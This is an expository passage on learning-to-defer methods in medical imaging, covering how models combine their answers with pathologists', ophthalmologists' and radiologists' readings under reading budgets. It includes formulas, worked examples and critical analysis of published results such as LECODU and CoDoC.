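LECODU chooses how many readers to consult but not which ones. It draws them at random and shuffles their answers during training, so the merging network can't learn that one pathologist is more reliable than another. This keeps the number of options small and avoids identifying the readers. The researchers concede that treating all readers as equals is unrealistic. A later gate by Zhang and colleagues chooses among identified readers.

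Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty, λ, for each reading. The datasets often had several conflicting labels per image and none known to be correct, so the researchers trained on consensus labels, which the CROWDLAB algorithm infers from the readers' answers and a model's predictions.

The medical test used Chaoyang, a set of image patches from colon slides in four classes, each labelled by three pathologists. The model alone was right on 82.4% of the test patches, and the pathologists on 86% to 99%. With 2,000 readings per 10,000 patches, LECODU reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the best method that could defer to only one reader. The earlier system in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which combines answers but never defers, reached 95.8%. With 10,000 readings per 10,000 patches, both LECODU and this earlier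 system reached 99.9%.

With 2,000 readings per 10,000 patches, LECODU makes 187 errors, compared with 1,756 for the model alone. This is surprisingly good, because if the readings account for the whole difference, more than three-quarters of them must have corrected an error by the model. Part of the gain may instead come from the merging network, which can change the model's answer without any reading. In two of the paper's five sample photographs, the gate strongly favoured using the model alone, yet the final label differed from the model's and was correct. The test may also overstate the system's accuracy, because at least two of the same three pathologists had agreed on a label for every test patch.

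In tests on CIFAR-10 with simulated readers, combining the readers' answers with the model's was more accurate than deferring to readers who were weaker than the model. When the model was 96.6% accurate and the readers were right about 80% of the time, deferring every image gave an accuracy of 79.9%, while LECODU reached 98.9% with the same number of readings. When the readers were right only half the time, LECODU barely improved on the model, with an accuracy of 96.1% compared with the model's 95.9%.

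### Readers who were not in the training data

Hospital staff change, and a new pathologist may make different errors from those in the training data. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups the training readers by their typical errors and trains a separate merging model for each group. A new reader labels a small set of images with known answers, 80 for Chaoyang, and the system assigns the reader to the group with the most similar errors. It accepts the reader only if the model alone is more accurate than they are on these images, because combining their answers can lower an excellent reader's accuracy.

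On Chaoyang, two of three test readers met this condition, and their average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 98.8%. The third was already 99.6% accurate and would have dropped to 99.3% with the system's help. Pitawela and colleagues also report that the system corrected 96.8% of the two readers' wrong answers and changed 4.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. The last figure doesn't fit the others, because changing that many right answers would make more than 3% of all answers wrong, while an accuracy of 98.8% means only 1.2% were wrong.

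The Chaoyang readers were not really new either, because the researchers simulated them from the error patterns of the dataset's three pathologists, whose labels had also been used for training. The test on CIFAR-10H is more convincing, although it isn't medical. For that test, the researchers simulated 2,571 readers from the errors of people who had not supplied training labels. The system accepted 2,022 of these readers, and all of them improved, with their average rising from 94.0% to 99.3%.

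### Asking for more than a label

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, use an artificial example to show how much accuracy deferral can lose. There are four possible diagnoses, and two yes-or-no facts determine which is correct. The model can establish only one of the facts, and the clinician only the other. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two options and must then guess, so each is right half the time. A gate that chooses between them can't do better than 50%, while a system that uses both facts is always right. Such a system would need only the clinician's guess, because the guess reveals the fact the model can't establish.

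The Learning to Ask method trains one model for cases without human input and another that also receives information from the clinician, which can be a diagnosis, a degree of certainty, an extra test result or a written report. If the budget allows questions on a share β of cases, the best rule is to ask when the expected reduction in loss exceeds a threshold, set so that no more than a share β of cases exceed it.

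The researchers tested Learning to Ask on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. The task was to decide whether the X-ray was free of four findings. Learning to Ask did no better than deferral when the simulated expert gave only a yes-or-no answer, but its accuracy was up to about 5% higher when the expert gave a probability for each finding. These probabilities were the shares of physicians who had reported each finding, so the system received the opinions of at least three people, while deferral used one simulated answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a single radiologist's statement of uncertainty would add.

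### Learning to correct an answer

A reader with a consistent bias can be useful even if their answers are often wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies this for numerical predictions and gives the example of a weather model that always forecasts too high a temperature. The model's raw forecasts may not be worth their price, but subtracting the bias could make them valuable. The paper's system chooses an expert and a correction formula before it buys the answer, then applies the formula to that answer.

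The system must learn the correction while deciding whether to keep paying for an expert's answers. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert can seem not worth paying for. If the system then stops asking that expert, it gets no more data to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore add a bonus for experts whose corrected answers might still turn out to be good, and adjust it for the errors made while learning. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the average extra cost compared with an ideal policy shrinks towards zero over time. In four tests, the system had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

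For diagnoses, the confusion matrix already provides this kind of correction. If the pathologist in the first example had a specificity of 60% instead of 95%, a reading of "cancer" would raise the probability from 30% to 49%, not 89%. Learning such corrections during clinical use would be harder than in the tests by Montreuil and colleagues. Their system received the true outcome after every prediction, but a hospital may wait months to find out whether a slide that everyone called clear was free of cancer.

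## Eye photographs: choosing cases when human reviews are limited

Most of the methods described so far assign a penalty to each human reading, and the penalty determines how many readings are made. A screening service, however, usually has a fixed number of readings and must decide which images get them. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade it from 1 (no disease) to 5. Patients with grade 3 or above need to see a specialist promptly, so the paper reduces the task to a yes-or-no decision about referral.

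### Ranking images by the doctors' advantage

Raghu and colleagues trained a diagnostic network on photographs that mostly had grades from one to three doctors. They tested it on a smaller set in which many doctors had graded each photograph separately and a group had then agreed on a final grade through discussion. They treated this final grade as the correct answer.

The gate consisted of two more small networks. One predicted whether the diagnostic model would disagree with the doctors' grades. The other predicted whether the doctors would disagree among themselves, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the doctors' error rate. The stand-in is imperfect because an image on which every doctor makes the same mistake counts as easy. The researchers subtracted the second prediction from the first to estimate the doctors' advantage over the model on each photograph, and sent the doctors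 the photographs where it was largest.

The total number of gradings by doctors was fixed, so if the model handled half of the photographs, each of the others received twice as many gradings, and the majority grade was used. Doctors alone were wrong on about 5.5% of photographs and the model alone on about 4%. The best division of the work between them had an error rate of about 3.5%.

Much of that last improvement probably came from the extra gradings. An individual doctor was less likely to err than the model on only about 5% of the test photographs, so with one doctor per deferred image, deferring more than that would not have helped, even with a perfect gate. A majority vote among several doctors can be more accurate. If three doctors each misread 10% of a group of images, and their errors are independent, the majority misreads only 2.8%. The real benefit is smaller because doctors tend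 to misread the same difficult photographs. The 3.5% result used the same amount of doctors' work, with a model's help, so it doesn't measure how much work a clinic could save.

A simpler gate used only the model's uncertainty, m(1 − m), where m is the model's probability that the patient needs a referral. This uncertainty is largest when m is 50%. The simpler gate also beat both the doctors and the model, but by less than the two error-predicting networks did. When the researchers ranked the photographs by the errors that the doctors and the model actually made, the results were far better still. No clinic could do this, but it suggests that predicting errors better may improve results more than a slightly better diagnostic model would.

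Raghu and colleagues also looked for photographs that a clinic could safely leave to the model even if the clinic regarded the model's errors as much worse than a doctor's. When they ranked photographs by how well they suited the model, the model made no errors on the first 44%, compared with the first 35% when they ranked by uncertainty alone. However, they used the test answers to find where the errors began, and a clinic would have to set the cutoff in advance. In a second set of photographs, with less reliable labels, two early errors in one of three training runs cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%. Finding no errors in 500 images, for example, is also still compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.6%.

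### The best choice under a fixed budget

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that ranking by the difference in error is the best possible policy for a given model. Write

g(x) = model's expected loss on x − clinician's expected loss on x

for the gain from deferring a case. If at most a share b of cases may go to the clinician, the best policy defers a case when

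g(x) > t,

where t is the lowest threshold, zero or higher, that no more than a share b of cases exceed.

To see why, suppose a gate defers an image with a gain of 0.02 and leaves the model another with a gain of 0.10. Swapping them prevents 0.08 errors on average without adding readings. Such swaps can keep reducing errors until every deferred image has at least as large a gain as every image left to the model, which is the division a threshold produces. The threshold never falls below zero because deferring images with negative gain would add errors. If the clinician is better than the model on only 5% of images, most of a 20% budget goes unused.

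The rule has the same form as the one for a price per deferral, with t in place of the price c. Setting the number of readings therefore determines the price t, which is roughly the number of errors that one more reading would prevent.

Nobody can observe g(x) for a new patient, so the gate again has to learn from past cases. Okati and colleagues' training algorithm ranks past cases by the model's loss minus the human's, trains the model only on the cases it will keep rather than defer to a human, and repeats the ranking with the improved model. A second network then learns to imitate these choices from the input alone. The theorem doesn't cover this second network's mistakes.

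A model trained for a particular budget also depends on the gate it was trained with. In an artificial example with 72 data points, a model trained to handle every case had an average loss of 0.0053 alone and 0.0020 with the best gate for it. A second model, trained together with its gate, had a loss of 0.0009. When the researchers paired the second model with the first model's gate, the loss rose to 0.0031, because that gate left it cases it had never learned to handle.

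On 24,783 tweets that people had checked for hate speech and 10,000 galaxy images, the method had the lowest error rate of the five that the researchers compared. Neither dataset is medical. The label counted as correct was the most common answer from the same people whose answers served as the human predictions, so the results overstate human accuracy.

### A budget for the thousand images

We can use the 1,000 images from the first section to see how much a budget lowers accuracy. Combining the two answers worked best for groups A and B, and deferring worked best for group C. The swap argument still holds if g(x) measures the gain from the better of these two routes. A reading then prevents 0.2 errors on average in group C, 0.05 in group B and 0.005 in group A, so the system should use its readings on C first, then B, then A.

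| Minimum coverage | Readings | Images that a clinician reads | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | none | 72 |
| 90% | 100 | all of C | 52 |
| 80% | 200 | all of C, 100 of B | 47 |
| 60% | 400 | all of C and B | 37 |
| 0% | 1,000 | all | 34 |

Leaving 60% of the images to the model adds only three errors compared with having a clinician read them all. Choosing the department's 200 readings by expected gain instead of at random reduces the errors at 80% coverage from about 64 to 47.

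As with deferral alone, a penalty per reading can't produce every level of coverage. Coverage is 100% at a penalty above 0.2 errors, 90% between 0.05 and 0.2, 60% between 0.005 and 0.05, and zero below that. To reach 80%, the department can set the penalty at exactly 0.05, where reading a group B image and leaving it to the model are equally good, and send each of these images to a clinician with a probability of one third. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives a rule of this form for models that may withhold an answer, with a threshold and a probability of accepting cases exactly on it. Random selection means that two patients with equivalent images get different treatment, which a department may find hard to justify. It could avoid this if a more detailed score separated the images within the group.

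The example also shows why a small change in price can make coverage jump. Raising the price from 0.049 to 0.051 cuts the number of readings from 400 to 100. Zhang and colleagues report that, in practice, small changes to the cost setting often send coverage to 0% or 100%. Real gates rarely give two images the same score, but when many scores are close together, a slight change in price still changes the decision for many images at once. Joint training probably makes this worse, because when a system defers more images of one kind, the model trains less on them and gets worse at them, which favors deferring even more of them.

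### Fixing the cut-off in advance

The usual way around this problem is post-hoc thresholding. Researchers train the system, sort the test cases by their deferral scores and choose the cut-off that gives the coverage they want. Zhang and colleagues call this impractical because it requires all the test cases before the first decision. Researchers do draw accuracy-coverage curves this way, but a hospital can instead compute scores for a set of past images, choose a cut-off that sends 20% of them to a clinician, and apply it to each new image as it arrives. The hospital doesn't need diagnoses for the past images, because coverage depends only on the scores.

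What the hospital gets is approximately the coverage it asked for. If C is the true coverage and n the number of past images, the standard error is about

√(C(1 − C)/n).

For 80% coverage and 1,000 past images, this is 1.3 percentage points, so the long-run coverage will usually lie between 77.5% and 82.5%. The workload also varies by chance from one batch to the next. For the next m images, the standard error becomes

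√(C(1 − C)(1/n + 1/m)).

Out of 1,000 new images, the clinicians should expect to read between 165 and 235 instead of exactly 200, and out of 100, between 12 and 28 instead of 20. A department that can't exceed 20 readings a day could collect the day's images and send the 20 with the highest scores to the clinicians. That is feasible in screening, where results are rarely needed within minutes.

Wu and Rus (2026) report a small check using real patient records in *Safe to Stop?*. They fixed several decision policies for an automated diagnosis system on one group of patients, then applied them unchanged to two more groups of 367 patients each. For the four policies they report, coverage differed between the two groups by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 3 points expected from chance alone.

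These calculations assume that new patients resemble the old ones. Suppose the department has set its rule for 80% coverage, sending all of group C and a third of group B to a clinician, and then takes over a specialist clinic's patients. Of every 1,000 images, 400 are now in group A, 400 in B and 200 in C. The same rule now sends 333 images to clinicians instead of 200. Using more old images to set the rule would not have prevented this. The department can restore 80% coverage by resetting the cut-off on recent images, but all 200 readings then go to group C, and the number of errors rises from 47 to 68.

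Zhang and colleagues have a stronger objection to using post-hoc curves to compare methods. On Chaoyang, the set of colon images from the previous section, their own method produced quite different curves when trained for 60% and for 20% coverage. A researcher who tries several settings and reports the best curve will overstate the method's performance. The artificial example by Okati and colleagues shows why the curves can differ, since a model trained for one division of the work may do badly under another. The problem is smaller if the model is already finished and only the gate is trained. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* reports that such a gate kept its performance at different deferral rates without retraining.

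### A cap on deferrals during training

A system can also be trained to stay within a budget. Zhang and colleagues penalize low coverage, and Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, caps deferrals in the diagnosis of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Zhan freezes the diagnostic model and trains only the gate, which determines whether to defer and to which of 12 readers. For each photograph, the gate receives eight numbers, including the model's probability of glaucoma, the quality of the image, a measure of how unusual the image is, and the size of the optic cup, a hollow in the head of the optic nerve that glaucoma enlarges.

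The gate outputs a probability of deferring each photograph. Write d for the average of these probabilities and ρ for the cap. Training minimises the cost of diagnostic errors and readers' time, plus

λ(d − ρ) + (μ/2) × max(0, d − ρ)².

The second term, whose strength μ is fixed, penalises exceeding the cap. The multiplier λ changes after each pass through the training data:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(d − ρ)),

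where η is a step size. While average deferral is above the cap, λ rises and each deferral becomes more expensive. When it is below the cap, λ falls, though never below zero. With a cap of 40% and a step size of 0.5, an average deferral of 60% would raise λ by 0.1. The multiplier is a price per reading, but training adjusts it to fit the budget, so nobody has to guess it. Two further terms discourage the gate from sending most of the work to a few readers, while Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, control each reader's workload directly.

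Zhan used 3,195 photographs from three public datasets: REFUGE from China, CHAKSU from India and ORIGA from Singapore. The diagnostic model had learned only from the Chinese photographs, and its accuracy dropped sharply on the other two sets.

| Test photographs | Number | Accuracy of the model alone | Share deferred | Accuracy with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 400 | 88.2% | 24.5% | 97.5% |
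| India | 336 | 73.2% | 49.1% | 95.8% |
| Singapore | 163 | 49.1% | 79.8% | 92.6% |
| All | 899 | 75.5% | 43.7% | 96.0% |

The gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from 211 to 21. Missed glaucoma cases rose from 9 to 15, out of 133. Zhan weighted a missed case at 2 and a false alarm at 1.5, which makes the gate a large improvement. Leaving aside readers' time, the gate is still an improvement unless a missed case counts for more than about 32 false alarms.

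The readers' workload depends heavily on the patients. The same gate sent a quarter of the Chinese photographs to readers and four-fifths of the Singaporean ones. The cap applies to the average over the training data, so a hospital whose patients resembled only the Singaporean group would have to supply readings for a far larger share of its photographs than the overall average.

Only the Indian dataset contains real diagnoses by individual readers. For the Chinese photographs, seven ophthalmologists had outlined the optic cup and disc, and Zhan generated their yes-or-no answers from these outlines with simulated errors. For the Singaporean photographs, Zhan borrowed answers from similar photographs with the same true diagnosis in the other two datasets. The accuracy after deferral is therefore partly simulated for 563 of the 899 test photographs. On the Indian photographs, the gate raised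 accuracy by more than 22 percentage points but also increased the number of missed cases from 4 to 8, out of 51.

Zhan also trained the gate ten times at each of several caps.

| Cap | Share deferred in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.1% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 23.6% | 91.3% |
| 40% | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 94.3% |
| 70% | 47.7% | 94.7% |
| none | 50.3% | 94.6% |

Average deferral stayed below every cap, and a cap of 40% barely reduced accuracy. But at 25%, the gate left about a fifth of its budget unused even though more deferrals would have helped. This happens because training limits the average probability of deferring, whereas in use the system takes the single most probable action. If the gate gives a photograph a 60% probability of deferral, divided equally between two readers, each reader has 30% and the model has 40%. The model therefore classifies the photograph,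 although training counted the photograph as 0.6 of a deferral. Adjusting the cut-off on validation images after training could let the system use the rest of its budget.

The advantage over simpler methods is also modest. Narasimhan and colleagues' approach, which adds a gate to a trained model without capping deferrals during training, reached 93.7% accuracy while deferring 38.8% of the photographs. Its combined penalty for errors and readers' time was 0.187 per photograph, compared with 0.181 for Zhan's gate.

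### Limiting errors instead of readings

A hospital may care more about how often the model is wrong than about how many images its clinicians read. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes two ways to set a limit when nobody can assign a penalty to withholding an answer. The system can maximise accuracy on the cases the model keeps, subject to a minimum coverage (the share of cases it keeps), or maximise coverage subject to a minimum accuracy on those cases.

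Suppose the department allows the model a 3% error rate on the images it decides alone. Of the 1,000 images, the model can then take all of group A and about 86 from group B, which leaves 314 for the clinicians. If the specialist clinic's patients arrive and the department keeps the 3% limit, the clinicians have to read 543 images. Under a limit on readings, the same change in patients left the workload at 200 and increased the errors. A department can't always meet both limits. At 80% coverage in the original example, the model makes 32 errors on its 800 images, or 4%, so a 3% limit would require more readings or a better model.

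Wu and Rus impose both limits on a system that diagnoses abdominal pain from the records of 1,834 emergency patients. A language model proposes a diagnosis and the next test. After each test result, a separate component accepts the diagnosis, continues testing or defers the patient. At most 25% of the diagnoses it accepts may be wrong, and it must accept a diagnosis for at least 70% of patients. The second condition prevents the system from achieving a low error rate by deferring nearly everyone.

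Before anyone uses a policy, a statistical test checks it against both limits on a new group of patients. One policy diagnosed 282 of 367 patients (77% coverage) and was wrong on 48 of those 282 (a 17% error rate). If the policy's true performance violated either limit, the chance of a result this good would be at most about 0.2%. The guarantee holds only if the researchers fix the policy before seeing these patients' diagnoses, but it doesn't require calibrated confidence scores from the system.

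On the last group of patients, a random mixture of three policies diagnosed 78.8% of patients and was wrong on 16.9% of those. When the language model decided when to stop testing, it diagnosed everyone and was wrong on 30.8%. Wu and Rus call these results exploratory because they had already seen the diagnoses during earlier development, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The mixture also passed in only 6 of 20 repetitions with different divisions of the development data, and the error rate exceeded the limit for some diagnoses even when the overall rate met it. The study had no clinicians' answers for the deferred patients, so it can't show whether deferring them would have led to better diagnoses.

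### Budgets for training labels

"Budgeted deferral" can also mean limiting the number of expert answers needed to train a system, as in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025). Standard methods require every expert to answer every training case. Having all 12 glaucoma readers diagnose all 1,411 of Zhan's training photographs would have required almost 17,000 readings before the gate went into use.

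The algorithm by DeSalvo and colleagues picks one expert at random for each training case. It keeps a set of candidate gates that fit the answers collected so far, and is more likely to request the expert's answer when these candidates differ on whether to use that expert. Answers that had a low probability of being requested get more weight in training, which corrects for the uneven sampling. In tests on several classification datasets, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert answers. The method does not limit how often the finished gate defers.

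## Mammograms and tuberculosis X-rays: adding deferral to a finished model

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't retrain it. Regulators approve a fixed version, and the manufacturer keeps the code and the training data. The hospital therefore can't train the model and the gate together, and has to add a deferral rule to a finished, or locked, model. Breast screening is a good place to test such rules, because screening services keep the radiologists' readings and the results of later biopsies.

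### Two cut-offs on one score

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a simple rule on data from the German screening programme. Their model gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicion of cancer. The system reports examinations that score below a lower cut-off as normal and flags those that score above an upper cut-off as suspicious. It sends the rest to a radiologist, who doesn't see the model's assessment.

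The researchers chose the cut-offs on validation data. In their main configuration, 97% of cancers scored above the lower cut-off and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one. The system therefore clears about 3% of cancers and flags about 2% of normal examinations without a radiologist's involvement.

In German screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference discusses any examination that either finds suspicious. Leibig and colleagues compared their system with one radiologist's decision before that conference. The dataset had almost 1.2 million examinations from eight sites. They trained the model on data from six sites and ran the stricter test on the other two, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. Cancers were far more common in this sample than in real screening, so they weighted the results to match the real proportion.

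For each configuration, the table lists the percentage of validation cancers above the lower cut-off and the percentage of normal examinations below the upper one.

| Configuration | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| 95% and 95% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 73.8% |
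| 97% and 98% (main) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The main configuration did better than the average radiologist on both measures, even though the model alone did worse on both. This was possible because the model was much more reliable when its scores were very high or very low. Its AUROC was 0.951 over all examinations and 0.982 over those it decided in the main configuration.

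The lower cut-off controls nearly all the workload, because most women are healthy and have low scores. The upper one affects only a few percent of examinations, but it strongly influences the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. With the lower cut-off fixed at 95%, moving the upper one from 99% to 95% raises sensitivity by almost 4 percentage points and lowers specificity by 3.

The data included only cancers that screening had found, not those that appeared between screening rounds, so the two radiologists together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. A model could not gain credit for spotting a cancer that both radiologists had missed, and the test can't show how many cancers the whole programme would miss. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both radiologists could use the system to save more time, but if both relied on the same model, no human would look at the examinations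 it cleared.

The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic decision. In the intended product, radiologists make the final decision. The software prefills normal reports and warns radiologists when they clear an examination that the model rates as highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists using a later version in routine practice accepted only 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw.

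### A gate that sees only the score

The best-known method for locked models is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. Most of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind.

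CoDoC learns from three items for each past case:

- the model's score
- the clinician's opinion
- the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

Adding deferral requires neither the images nor access to the model's inner workings. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

A locked model may return only a score, which is then the only input for a gate that relies on the model. In principle, the gate could also use the image, as Zhan's glaucoma gate did by measuring image quality and unusualness. But a gate with many inputs needs many past cases in which the model and the clinician disagree, and in screening very few of those cases involve cancer. A gate with one input needs far less data and can work with any manufacturer's model.

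The drawback is that the gate treats all images with the same score alike. Suppose two mammograms both score 0.4, and one shows dense tissue, where radiologists often overlook tumours. The gate can't leave that one to the model and defer the other.

Unlike Chow's rule, CoDoC doesn't need the score to be a correct probability, because it estimates from the records how accurate the model and the clinicians were at each score. If a model's score of 0.9 has always corresponded to a 75% probability, the records reflect that.

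Other researchers prefer to measure uncertainty separately. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center explains in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) that deep networks tend to be overconfident. She and her colleagues used a model that estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that probability. They set their cut-offs on half of 41,469 Dutch examinations and tested them on the other half. The model decided 38% of examinations alone, while the recall rate and the cancer detection rate hardly changed. A hospital can use this approach only if its model provides enough information to estimate the uncertainty.

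### Finding where the clinician has the advantage

Write z for the model's score and θ for the cut-off above which the model answers "disease". CoDoC maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of sensitivity.

Deferring a case changes the result only if the clinician disagrees with the model. Below θ, the model answers "no disease", so only the patients whom the clinician flags matter. Each diseased patient among them is a gain from deferral, and each healthy one is a loss. Above θ, only the patients whom the clinician clears matter, and the gains and losses swap. The advantage of deferring at score z is therefore

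A(z) = λ × f(z, flagged | diseased) − (1 − λ) × f(z, flagged | healthy)

if z is below θ, and

A(z) = (1 − λ) × f(z, cleared | healthy) − λ × f(z, cleared | diseased)

if z is above it. Here f(z, flagged | diseased) describes how common it is, among diseased patients, to have a score of z and a clinician who flags the case. The other three curves work in the same way. CoDoC estimates all four from past cases and defers wherever A(z) is positive. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rule for a gate that sees only the score.

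An invented example shows how λ affects the rule. A clinic has records of 10,000 mammograms, 100 of them from patients with cancer, and its model classifies a mammogram as cancer when the score is above 0.5.

| | Scores from 0.3 to 0.4 | Scores from 0.6 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | no cancer | cancer |
| Clinician disagrees on | 6 cancers, 40 healthy women | 3 cancers, 80 healthy women |
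| Deferral changes sensitivity by | +6 points | −3 points |
| Deferral changes specificity by | −0.40 points | +0.81 points |
| Decision if λ = 0.5 | defer | leave to the model |
| Decision if λ = 0.05 | leave to the model | defer |

Because cancers are so rare, λ = 0.5 makes one missed cancer count as much as 99 false alarms, and the clinician double-checks images the model would clear. At λ = 0.05, a missed cancer counts as much as about five false alarms, and the clinician mainly filters out the model's false alarms.

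*Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI confidence on brain scans, notes that decisions based on disease probabilities can go wrong when the disease becomes more or less common. CoDoC is partly protected because its four curves describe diseased and healthy patients separately. If cancer became twice as common and nothing else changed, the gate would still defer the same ranges of scores. But at λ = 0.5 a missed cancer would then count as much as 49 false alarms instead of 99, so a clinic that wanted to keep its old priorities would have to change λ.

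### Why a few cancers give unstable cut-offs

An alternative is to try many pairs of cut-offs and keep the pair that gives the best results on past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues call this threshold search and cite the study by Leibig and colleagues as an example. Threshold search works badly when the past cases include few cancers.

Suppose the records contain three cancers that the model missed and the clinician caught, with scores of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.44. Suppose also that they agree on every case with a score between 0.12 and 0.31. Any lower cut-off in that gap gives the same accuracy on the records. But among future patients, a cut-off of 0.30 would miss a similar cancer that scored 0.28, while a cut-off of 0.13 could send thousands more healthy women's images to radiologists.

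CoDoC avoids the tie by smoothing the four curves with kernel density estimation, which replaces each past case with a small hump centred on its score and adds up the humps. The smoothed advantage has a value even between cases, and it crosses zero at definite points, which become the cut-offs. A separate validation set determines the width of the humps. If they are too narrow, the instability returns, and if they are too wide, they blur real differences between neighbouring scores.

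Smoothing and threshold search gave nearly identical results on the large British and Bangladeshi datasets. Smoothing did better on a dataset from NYU Langone Health in New York, which had only 26 cancers for tuning. An estimated sensitivity of 85% has a standard error of 7 percentage points when it is based on 26 cancers, compared with about 2 points for the 243 cancers in the British data used to fit the gate.

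### The British test

In British breast screening, a second radiologist reads each mammogram after the first, and there is often a third opinion if they disagree. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from two English centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. This count includes cancers that screening missed, so the sensitivities are much lower than in the German study.

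They simulated two kinds of deferral, one to the first reader only and one to the full double-reading process. For each, they tuned one version for sensitivity and one for specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
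| CoDoC with first reader, for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with double reading, for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% | about 0.7 |
| CoDoC with double reading, for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | about 0.7 |

The last row shows the main result. Compared with double reading, CoDoC found about as many cancers, raised fewer false alarms and cut the radiologists' readings by two thirds. If each deferred case gets the usual 2.1 readings, the model decides about two thirds of cases alone.

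The preprint's abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, and Dvijotham and Cemgil repeat that figure in their statement on the published article, but the preprint's detailed results suggest about 20%. Specificity rises from 96.1% to 96.9%, so false alarms fall from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, or by roughly 200 women in this test. The recall rate falls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. About 11 of those recalled have cancer in either case, so false alarms fall from about 37 to 30 per 1,000, a similar reduction.

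Dvijotham and Cemgil also write that CoDoC did this without missing any true positives. But equal sensitivity means only that CoDoC and double reading detected the same number of cancers. CoDoC may have missed some that double reading detected, and detected others that double reading missed.

The versions tuned for sensitivity involve a larger trade-off than the preprint's wording suggests. It describes their specificity as "non-inferior", meaning that any shortfall is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 0.05, which for specificity is presumably 5 percentage points. That is very wide when double reading raises false alarms for only 3.9% of healthy women. CoDoC with double reading found about 14 more cancers than double reading alone but raised about 250 more false alarms, an increase of a quarter. A screening service might well accept that trade-off.

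Dvijotham and colleagues state that CoDoC with only the first reader was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. The version with that workload was a clear improvement on one reader but not on double reading. Its specificity was slightly higher than double reading's, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which is about 13 missed cancers.

The gate also worked for radiologists whose readings had not contributed to its training. Sensitivity, specificity or both improved for every such reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. For women over 70, the model's specificity was much worse than the reader's. CoDoC was not given the patient's age, but it deferred more of these women's images, presumably because their scores fell more often in the range that it defers. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but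 the result was still no better than the reader alone.

### Two American datasets

The first American test used the same model at a community screening centre whose patients were not in its training data. Radiologists there also had three-dimensional breast images, which the model did not. Among 8,981 examinations with 174 cancers, the model alone had a sensitivity of 48.3% and a specificity of 86.3%, compared with 50.0% and 88.0% for the radiologists. One version of CoDoC raised sensitivity to 56.9% at a specificity of 87.5%, and another raised specificity to 91.2% at the radiologists' sensitivity. Both versions needed a radiologist for only about half of the examinations.

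The diagnostic model stayed unchanged, but the gate needed local records. The researchers fitted the gate and chose its settings using 8,783 examinations from the same centre, including 139 cancers. They also report that a gate tuned on only 40 local cases beat both the model and the radiologists. Forty examinations drawn at random would contain fewer than one cancer on average, so either the sample was specially chosen or the 40 were all cancers. Finding 40 cancers at this centre would take about 2,500 examinations.

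The second test used a different developer's model on 7,074 examinations from NYU Langone Health. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, again with about half the readings. The model alone had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%. CoDoC and the radiologists each detected 29 of the 30 cancers and the model alone detected 26, so one cancer more or less would change a sensitivity by over 3 points. The gain in specificity is much more certain because it was measured on thousands of healthy women.

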